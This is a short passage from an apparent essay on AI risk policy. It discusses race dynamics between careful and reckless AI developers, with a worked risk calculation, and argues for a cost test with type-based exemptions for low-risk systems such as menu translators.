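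A careful developer that waits may also lose users to a careless one. If its own model carries a yearly risk of 1 in a million, a rival's carries 1 in 100,000, and risk rises in step with use, then losing a fifth of its users to the rival adds 1.8 in a million to the total yearly risk, which is more than the careful developer could remove by shutting down. But every developer can make this argument about the others. Whitworth reports that the head of one AI company privately told Russell that none of them could pull out of the race. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies may each behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to do so.

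A cost test can take both kinds of delay into account without a boundary. A boundary saves people from having to do the calculation, which is most useful for systems that have no plausible way to cause a catastrophe, such as a program that translates menus. Regulators could exempt those systems by type after checking that nobody can describe how they would do serious harm, without needing to know whether the risk is 1 in a billion or 1 in a trillion. They would have to review the exemption if somebody connected the menu translator to something more capable.
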